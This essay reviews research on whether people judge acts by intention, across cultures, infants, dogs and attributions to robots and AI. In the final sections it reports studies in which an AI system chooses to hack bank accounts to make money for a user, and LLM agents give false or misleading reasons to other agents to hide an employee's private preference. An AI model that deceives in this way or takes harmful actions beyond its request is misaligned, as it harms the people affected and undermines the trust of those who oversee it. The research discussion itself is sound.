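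Surian and colleagues also cite a study in which children who passed a two-toy version of Woodward's task at seven months were better at judging by intention when they were five. This suggests that recognising goals and judging by intention are connected, though infants who pay more attention might do better at both. Surian and colleagues favour continuous development over a radical change in children's concepts.

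### The same stories in ten societies

Most of these children and infants grew up in Western or industrialised societies. Piaget's explanation implies that people everywhere come to judge by intention as they grow up. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested this with 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine.

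Each person heard four short stories in which a man hits someone, takes someone's bag, poisons a village's water supply or eats a forbidden food. He acts on purpose in one story and by accident in another, for example by mistaking the bag for his own. The other two stories don't say what he intended, but one gives him a reason to do it and the other gives him a reason not to. Participants used five-point scales to rate how bad the act was, whether he should be punished and what others would think of him.

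Overall, the odds of a one-point harsher rating were five times as high when someone acted on purpose or with a motive. They were 20 times as high for theft, seven times as high for poisoning and only 1.5 times as high for the forbidden food, a difference just short of statistical significance. The effect of intention was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. Intention made no overall difference among the Himba, who are herders in Namibia, or the people of Yasawa Island in Fiji.

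The researchers also varied the man's excuse for hitting someone. All ten societies accepted self-defence as an excuse, as well as needing to reach a bucket to put out a fire. No society excused a man who hit someone because he believed that hitting weak people toughens them up. Insanity and honest mistakes made a large difference in the two Western societies but none in Yasawa.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that people in every society use intentions or reasons in some moral judgments, but that how they use them varies between societies, even when they judge serious harm. Participants' ratings of badness and punishment rose and fell together, unlike the judgments of wrongness and punishment in Cushman's experiments. Harm occurred in every version of the stories, so the study cannot show how much weight people gave to the outcome.

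The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that the ratings are comparable. In *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment* (2016), he points out that Yasawans gave almost the same mild rating to every act, and suspects they thought pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper way to answer. The theft in the story also takes place among strangers, while nearly everyone on Yasawa knows each other. Clark Barrett replied that how people interpreted the stories might explain some or even all of the differences, and that the team had chosen breadth over a detailed study of each place.

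Sperber's suspicion about the scale doesn't explain everything. Yasawans gave milder ratings for self-defence and for putting out a fire, so they were evidently willing to use the scale when they thought a difference mattered. His other objection is harder to answer without the local knowledge he wanted the researchers to include.

### Other minds in Fiji

Ethnographers have reported that people in many Pacific societies consider it impossible or improper to say what someone else is thinking, a view anthropologists call the opacity of mind. *God's mind on morality* describes the mind as being inside the head as if in an opaque vessel. Among the Bosavi of Papua New Guinea, for example, when a child says someone is sad, adults correct her by stating what anyone can see, such as that the person is crying.

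McNamara, Willard and colleagues tested whether such norms affect moral judgment in *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, comparing 151 Yasawans with 219 Indo-Fijians and 561 Canadians and Americans. Indo-Fijians descend from labourers whom the British brought from India. Like Yasawans, they depend heavily on their families, and both groups live under the same government, but Indo-Fijians have no norm against discussing other people's thoughts. If a close-knit way of life were enough to make intentions matter less, both Fijian groups should have differed from the North Americans in the same way.

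The researchers included failed attempts as well as the usual accidents, to see which of the two people considered worse. Yasawans judged accidents more harshly than failed attempts, and gave outcomes more weight than the other two groups did. This supports the idea that norms about minds themselves affect these judgments, although the two Fijian groups also differ in religion, history and work.

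In a second study, the researchers asked new groups of Yasawans and North Americans to think about either God's thoughts or God's actions before they judged. Yasawans who had thought about God's thoughts judged failed attempts more harshly than accidents, the reverse of the usual Yasawan pattern. So a short exercise was enough to get them to use intentions in their judgments.

### Kinship and liability

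Curtin, Barrett and colleagues, in *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, look to family life to explain why societies give intention different weight. They scored each of the ten societies on nine practices, including marriage between cousins, living with extended family, and clans that own land together. They argue that where families are this closely connected, people can predict what someone will do from his obligations and relatives, and gain less by working out what he is thinking. Ignoring intentions may also keep the peace. If a man from one clan kills a man from another, the clans can agree that a death occurred more easily than they can agree on whether he meant to cause it.

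Intention tended to make less difference to judgments of theft, hitting and poisoning in societies with stronger kinship ties, which fits this theory. The gap between intended and unintended acts was 1.35 standard deviations in Los Angeles and 1.80 in Storozhnitsa, but only 0.08 in Yasawa. The relationship is far from perfect, though. The Sursurunga also had some of the strongest kinship ties in the sample, and their gap was 0.85, more than half that of Los Angeles. With only ten societies, it is hard to separate kinship from other things that set the two Western societies apart, such as their courts and schools.

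The same researchers searched descriptions of 146 societies for strict liability, which means holding people responsible for harm whatever they intended. Only 38 of the societies were described in enough detail to judge. Of these, 16 clearly had such rules, 10 had them in part and 12 did not. Strict liability was somewhat more common where kinship was more intensive, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no relationship. Most of the cases involved killings, so the survey doesn't show whether these societies also ignore intention for minor harms, such as a broken pot.

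### Do people fail to infer intentions or decline to use them?

Curtin and colleagues think that Yasawans do not usually have intentions in mind when they judge. If Yasawans were privately considering intentions but leaving them out of their answers, a reminder about thoughts should have made little difference. But the reminder was about God's thoughts, and people who think it improper to look into a neighbour's mind may feel freer to do so after thinking about a being who can. The experiment therefore shows that Yasawans can use intentions in their judgments, but not whether they consider them when nobody reminds them.

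Yasawans may also disbelieve a story's claim that an act was accidental. McNamara and colleagues suggest that they could be reluctant to accept that anyone acts by accident, because they suspect a hidden motive or sorcery. They would then treat an accident like a deliberate act because they see an intention in both.

Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, distinguish three claims about a society that seems to ignore intentions: its members gain too little from considering them, they think it is wrong to consider them, or they never learned how. Barrett and Saxe reject all three as descriptions of whole societies. Barrett also co-authored the ten-society study and the kinship study, so the disagreement is partly about how to interpret his own data.

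Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that people in Madagascar expect incest to bring disaster on the community even if the couple did not know they were related, and everyone has to help repair the damage. Yet the same people clearly distinguish an accident from a deliberate act when someone breaks a neighbour's bucket or kills a neighbour's chicken. According to Astuti and Bloch, they understand the role of intention in incest too, but are also troubled by what incest would mean for society.

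The Ku Waru of Papua New Guinea say that nobody can know another person's mind. Yet parents there talk to their children about lying and deceit more than North American parents do. The anthropologist Alan Rumsey concludes that the norm makes people suspicious of what others say about their intentions. This suspicion implies that they do think about intentions. Americans also sometimes ignore intention. They think a driver who exceeds the speed limit by accident has still broken it, and they hold a company responsible for accidents that nobody in it could have foreseen.

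These examples make it unlikely that any society lacks the ability to judge by intention, but they don't show that societies give intention equal weight overall. In the ten-society data, the effect of intention varied about as much between societies (a variance of 0.26) as between stories (0.25). Barrett and Saxe argue from the same data that context matters more than culture, because societies varied about twice as much in how they judged each kind of story as in how much difference intention made. But the larger figure reflects how bad people in each society thought theft or poisoning was, whatever the man intended.

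Carelessness complicates these comparisons, as it does the ones with children. People who depend on a scarce water supply may think that anyone who puts something in it should check first. They may then condemn a man who poisons it by mistake because they hold him to a stricter standard of care, even if they take into account what he knew.

People who give intention different weight may also be deciding different things. Among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, village courts settle many disputes with a payment that restores good relations, usually with help from the offender's relatives. These courts don't need to establish what a first offender intended, but they send serious or repeated cases to the formal courts, which do need to establish intent. American courts can likewise make someone pay for an accident without accusing him of wrongdoing, and they reserve punitive damages for conduct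 such as reckless indifference.

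## Which things do people treat as having goals or intentions?

In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving triangles and a circle. According to Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, viewers described it as a social scene with pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. The film showed only simple shapes, so viewers must have relied on how the shapes moved.

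Someone who says that a triangle is chasing a circle is using intentional language. Thinking of a chase may also help her predict where the triangle will go next. But she can do both without believing that the triangle has a mind. Most studies measure only one of these three things. Experiments with infants measure what they expect to happen, while many studies of robots and AI systems record the words adults choose.

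### Does a thing have to move by itself?

Many psychologists thought that infants attribute goals only to things that seem to move by themselves. The small circle in the 1995 jumping experiment seemed to move this way. In *Goal attribution without agency cues*, Csibra, Gergely and colleagues (1999) tested whether infants need this cue to attribute goals.

*The role of behavioural cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy* (Biro, Csibra and Gergely, 2007) describes the main experiment. A shape flew in from outside the screen, so infants never saw what had set it moving. It followed a smooth arc, like something thrown, just cleared a rectangle and landed next to a target. The height of the arc varied with the height of the rectangle from trial to trial. Once the rectangle was gone, infants of 9 and 12 months looked longer at the old arc than at a new straight path.

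For a control group, the arc varied in the same way, but the rectangle hung in the air and left the straight path clear. These infants showed no particular expectation. So infants attribute a goal to something only if adjusting its movement to its surroundings makes that movement an efficient way to get somewhere.

Infants might still assume that anything moves by itself unless they see otherwise. Biro and colleagues therefore showed 42 twelve-month-olds a small circle that started moving only when another circle hit it. Its arc again matched the rectangle's height, and the infants again looked longer at the arc once the rectangle was gone. This experiment provides weaker evidence than the 1999 one because it had no control group and the difference was not far above the threshold for statistical significance.

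Self-propulsion did matter when the movement was ambiguous. Another 83 twelve-month-olds watched a circle roll straight across the screen to a target, which could be either an efficient action or the effect of a push. For half of them, the circle moved as soon as another circle touched it. For the rest, it moved half a second after the touch, as if by itself. The infants then saw the circle jump over a new obstacle, bump into it, or hop with nothing in its way. Those who had seen the pause looked longest at the pointless hop, while those who had seen the immediate push looked about equally long at all three.

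The researchers had predicted that infants who saw the pause would also be surprised by the bump, since it kept the circle from its target, but these infants were not. Biro and colleagues suggest that they considered two possible goals for the circle, reaching the target and getting away from the other circle that had touched it, and that bumping into the obstacle fits the second. As evidence that each infant accepted both goals, they report a correlation of 0.825 between how much longer an infant looked at the hop than at the jump and how much longer the infant looked at the hop than at the bump. But both differences include the time spent looking at the hop, so they would be correlated even if the infants looked at random. The experiment is better evidence that self-propulsion makes infants more likely to form some expectation than that these infants considered both goals.

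### Does it have to look human?

In 2005, Kamewari and colleagues showed six-and-a-half-month-old infants a person, a humanoid robot and a box, each going around an obstacle to reach something. The infants attributed a goal to the person and the robot but not to the box, although the box moved by itself. This suggested that young infants think only humans and human-like things have goals.

However, the box had approached its target in the same way every time. Csibra (2008), in *Goal attribution to inanimate agents by 6.5-month-old infants*, repeated the test with a box that went round the obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. Infants of the same age expected it to go straight once the obstacle was gone. Reaching the same place by different routes is better evidence that the place is the box's goal, because a box that always follows the same curve might be running on a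 track.

| What infants saw | Age | Did they attribute a goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Person or humanoid robot going round an obstacle | 6.5 months | Yes |
| Box that always took the same route | 6.5 months | No |
| Box that varied its route | 6.5 months | Yes |
| Shape from off screen, clearing rectangles of different heights | 9 and 12 months | Yes |
| The same shape, with the rectangle out of its way | 9 and 12 months | No |
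| Circle that another circle pushed, clearing rectangles of different heights | 12 months | Yes |

Csibra calls variable behaviour the most important behavioural cue that something has a goal. It isn't strictly necessary, because the infants in Kamewari's study attributed goals to the person and the robot without it, and the hanging rectangle shows that it isn't sufficient either. The only requirement common to all the barrier experiments is that the movement make sense as a way of reaching the goal. Human appearance, self-propulsion and variable routes each help, especially when infants are young or the movement is ambiguous.

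The evidence is least certain for the youngest infants. In 1999 Csibra and colleagues found that 6-month-olds did not yet expect efficient action, so the displays in later studies may have been easier for infants to follow. By 17 months, infants seem to treat a humanoid robot much like a person. Manzi (2022), in *Infants’ Prediction of Humanoid Robot’s Goal-Directed Action*, tracked the eyes of 30 infants as they watched a person or a robot reach for a target. The infants anticipated both actions equally, although they looked more at the robot's face than at the person's.

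Biro and colleagues think that infants gradually learn which features go with goals. Most things with faces move by themselves and pursue goals, so an observer who sees a face can guess that something has goals without watching it for a while first. But how something moves can easily outweigh whether it has a face. A walker who sees what looks like a twig drop from a tree and hurry behind the trunk will decide at once that it was an animal.

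### What dogs expect

If goal attribution depends on general features of movement, other species may attribute goals too. In *Perception of animacy leads to expectation of goal-directed behaviour in dogs*, Gedai, Miklósi and Abdai (2026) tested 80 dogs in four groups of 20. One group first watched a person walk around a room. The other three first watched a remote-controlled car or a small rolling robot. The object came when a person called it in one group, and stopped, started and changed speed by itself in another. In the last group, it crossed the room at a constant speed, while screens hid where it started, stopped and turned.

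The person or machine then approached the same one of two objects about ten times, and the researchers swapped the objects' positions. On the next trial, before the actor had turned towards either object, dogs in all four groups looked more at the one it had approached before. They also looked at that object longer when the actor took its usual route, which now led to the other object, than when the actor went to the old object.

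The paper's title attributes these expectations to the perception of animacy, but the experiment doesn't establish that, because the dogs that at first saw no sign of self-propulsion behaved like the rest. Gedai and colleagues point out that these dogs later saw the machine start and turn, so they may have come to see it as animate too. The researchers recommend a control in which dogs see something else set the machine in motion.

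A simpler explanation is that the dogs may have learned from ten visits to one object that this was the object to watch, without expecting anybody to want it. Nothing blocked the actor's way, so the experiment could not test whether dogs expect efficient action. The dogs often looked at neither object, so there is less data than one would expect from the number of animals. Earlier results conflict. A 2014 study found that dogs expected a person, but not a box, to keep approaching the same object, while a 2024 study found no such expectation for either.

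### What reasons do people expect from a robot?

In 2019, Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle compared how people explain the behaviour of people and of robots. According to Kopecka and Such's summary of that work in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), people explain the intentional actions of both by citing beliefs, desires and the causal history of reasons. With robots, they can also cite the program.

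Kopecka and Such asked 180 people in the United Kingdom how they would expect a household robot to explain its actions. Sixty saw a picture of a machine with a gripper arm, 60 saw a small humanoid, and 60 saw a robot that looks very like a woman. Each person explained ten chores, which produced 1,800 explanations.

People referred to a mental capacity in 64 per cent of their explanations for the machine with the gripper, 72 per cent for the small humanoid and 74 per cent for the most human-like robot. Appearance made some difference, but the correlation was weak (0.18). Most of the explanations that referred to a mental capacity cited what the robot perceived, wanted or knew. Only four mentioned a feeling, and two mentioned a choice between alternatives. People were more likely to say that the least human-like robot had "scanned" something or used a sensor, but they cited programming about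 equally often for all three.

These percentages depend on how the researchers classified the answers. They counted "To keep the plant healthy" as a desire and "The fridge was empty" as a perception, although neither mentions a mental state. Malle would also count the first as a desire, but on Perner and Roessler's view, someone can cite an empty fridge as a good reason to order food without thinking about the robot's mind.

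People are more cautious when researchers ask about minds directly. In a 2016 study that Kopecka and Such cite, participants attributed mental capacities only to robots that were sufficiently humanlike. Kopecka and Such suggest that people may spontaneously perceive a mind even in the machine with the gripper, but hesitate to say so when asked. It is just as possible that people never thought it had one. "It wanted to keep the plant healthy" is a convenient way to describe what a watering robot does, and the researchers had told everyone that the robot was autonomous and would explain itself.

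### Is the AI joking or mistaken?

To recognize irony, a listener has to decide whether the speaker meant the opposite of what they said. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, gave 59 Mandarin speakers short written dialogues. In one, somebody says "I ate fried chicken all day today", and the reply is "You ate so healthily!" All participants read the same replies, but the researchers told 30 of them that the replies came from a person and 29 that they came from an AI companion.

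Participants later said how they had understood each reply that did not fit the remark before it. The table shows how many times each group chose each of the main answers.

| Interpretation | Reply from a person | Reply from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Irony | 842 | 634 |
| Misunderstanding | 177 | 455 |
| Politeness | 102 | 40 |

People were more likely to see a mistake when they thought an AI had replied, but irony was still their most common answer. Rao and colleagues call this a partial intentional stance. But people usually attribute misunderstandings to a mind too. Someone who takes Dennett's stance can explain the odd reply by a false belief about what the other speaker ate. The results show that people less often credited the AI with a deliberate joke, not that they stopped treating it as something that can understand or misunderstand.

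Rao and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. Ironic replies produced a larger late response than literal ones, by 0.62 microvolts in the group that read a person's replies and 0.35 microvolts in the AI group. They think this response reflects the effort of rejecting the literal meaning and working out the intended one, so they interpret the smaller difference in the AI group as evidence that people attribute less intention to an AI.

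But the difference was also smaller in participants who considered AI more sincere or trustworthy, and the researchers conclude that these participants needed less effort to understand the irony. If they are right, a smaller response can't show whether people attributed less intention or attributed it more easily. Participants' statements about the replies are clearer evidence.

### Who caused the harm, the AI or the person using it?

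Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people in Britain and America about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. In their first study, a user asks the system to make money, and the system chooses to do it by hacking. Fifty people rated the AI higher than the user, on a scale from 0 to 100, for causal role (80 against 42), blame (78 against 45) and ability to foresee the harm (68 against 38).

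A second study, with about 160 people, varied who had made the decisions. The table gives the average ratings.

| Who decided | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user chose to make money by hacking | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The user chose to make money; the AI chose hacking | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

The AI carries out the hacking in all three versions, so being closer to the harm can't explain the user's higher ratings in the first row. People seem to have based their ratings on who chose the harmful plan, much as they do when they judge how wrong a human act is. Once the AI had chosen the means, giving it its own goal as well made almost no difference to the ratings.

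However, people judged humans and AI systems by slightly different standards. In a third study, which reversed the roles, a person who obeyed an AI's instruction to hack the accounts received a causal rating of 84, compared with 62 for an AI that obeyed a person. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see the AI as less free to refuse. A human who follows a criminal instruction could have refused, and so probably shares the aim behind it.

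The next study added a developer who had either ignored the results of a safety test or never run one. The 159 participants rated the developer's causal role about as high as that of a user who ordered the hacking or an AI that chose it. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings compared with the earlier study but hardly changed the AI's.

A final study suggests that some of this depends on how many parties a story mentions. When the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, the causal rating of a user who had only asked for money fell from 51 to 25, even though the request was equally innocent.

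High ratings for the AI do not prove that people believe it has a mind. Something can be a cause without having a mind, and some people may have used "blame" to mean little more than "cause". Rating foreseeability comes closer to attributing a mental capacity, and about a quarter of the explanations in the first study referred to intent or foresight. Unlike Cushman, Carro and Lagnado did not ask about punishment. Even if they had, it would be hard to know what people meant by saying that a computer program should be punished.

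### Do intentional terms for AI prove anything?

Researchers also use intentional language for AI systems. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues criticised them for labelling a system's behaviour with folk-psychological terms and then treating the label as proof of a mental state. Freire and colleagues worry that experts who write this way assume the understanding or agency that is in dispute. They distinguish describing a system as if it had goals from claiming that it has intentions or understanding, a claim that needs separate evidence.

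People usually defend intentional terms by saying that they help predict behaviour. On this view, if someone can predict what a system will do by treating it as having a goal, the description is useful regardless of how the system works inside. Dennett defends the intentional stance in the same way.

The infant experiments offer a standard for judging both positions. Researchers tested whether infants attribute goals rather than assuming so because adults would describe the films that way. They changed the situation, predicted what infants would expect, and added control groups to test simpler explanations. Even when infants passed, Csibra and Gergely declined to conclude that infants attribute mental states. Researchers can test a claim that an AI system has a goal in the same kind of way, although the infants were observers attributing goals to something else, and here the question is whether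 the AI system itself has one.

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) comes fairly close to this. It uses a simulated company in which AI agents assign staff to tasks on behalf of employees. Two of the agents find private messages showing that their employee refuses to work with a colleague called Bob, and other agents then press them for reasons. When given a standard instruction to keep private matters private, 135 of the 140 agents running on open-weight models tried to avoid pairing their employee with Bob, and 107 of these gave a false or misleading reason, such as claiming their employee was better suited to another task.

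The researchers call this deception, which they define by behaviour. An agent deceives if it systematically attempts to make another agent believe something false, whether or not it intends to. They leave intention out because a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. Their definition still refers to a goal, so it is closer to a teleological explanation than a mentalistic one.

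In one version, an agent could accept a meeting request from another colleague and then use it as an excuse to miss a meeting with Bob. As a control, the researchers removed the employee's wish to avoid Bob, and agents then treated the request as optional and did not cite it as a reason. This is what we would expect if the excuse served the goal of avoiding him, and it is better evidence than the label "deception" alone.

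Summerfield and colleagues are therefore right to criticise the step from a label to a mental state, which the control does not justify. Their criticism is less persuasive against descriptions of behaviour by its goal that researchers have tested. But defenders of these descriptions sometimes test them too weakly. Almost any behaviour fits some goal after the fact, so researchers have to make the prediction beforehand, and it has to differ from what a simpler account predicts. For example, a model that had only learned what excuses people make in such situations might also stop making them once there was nothing to hide.

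Taraz and colleagues use another term from human psychology, "motivated reasoning", for agents that acknowledge evidence against their claims but still conclude that the claims are not false. By the same standard, the term would be justified if the same model weighed that evidence more fairly when nothing depended on the answer.
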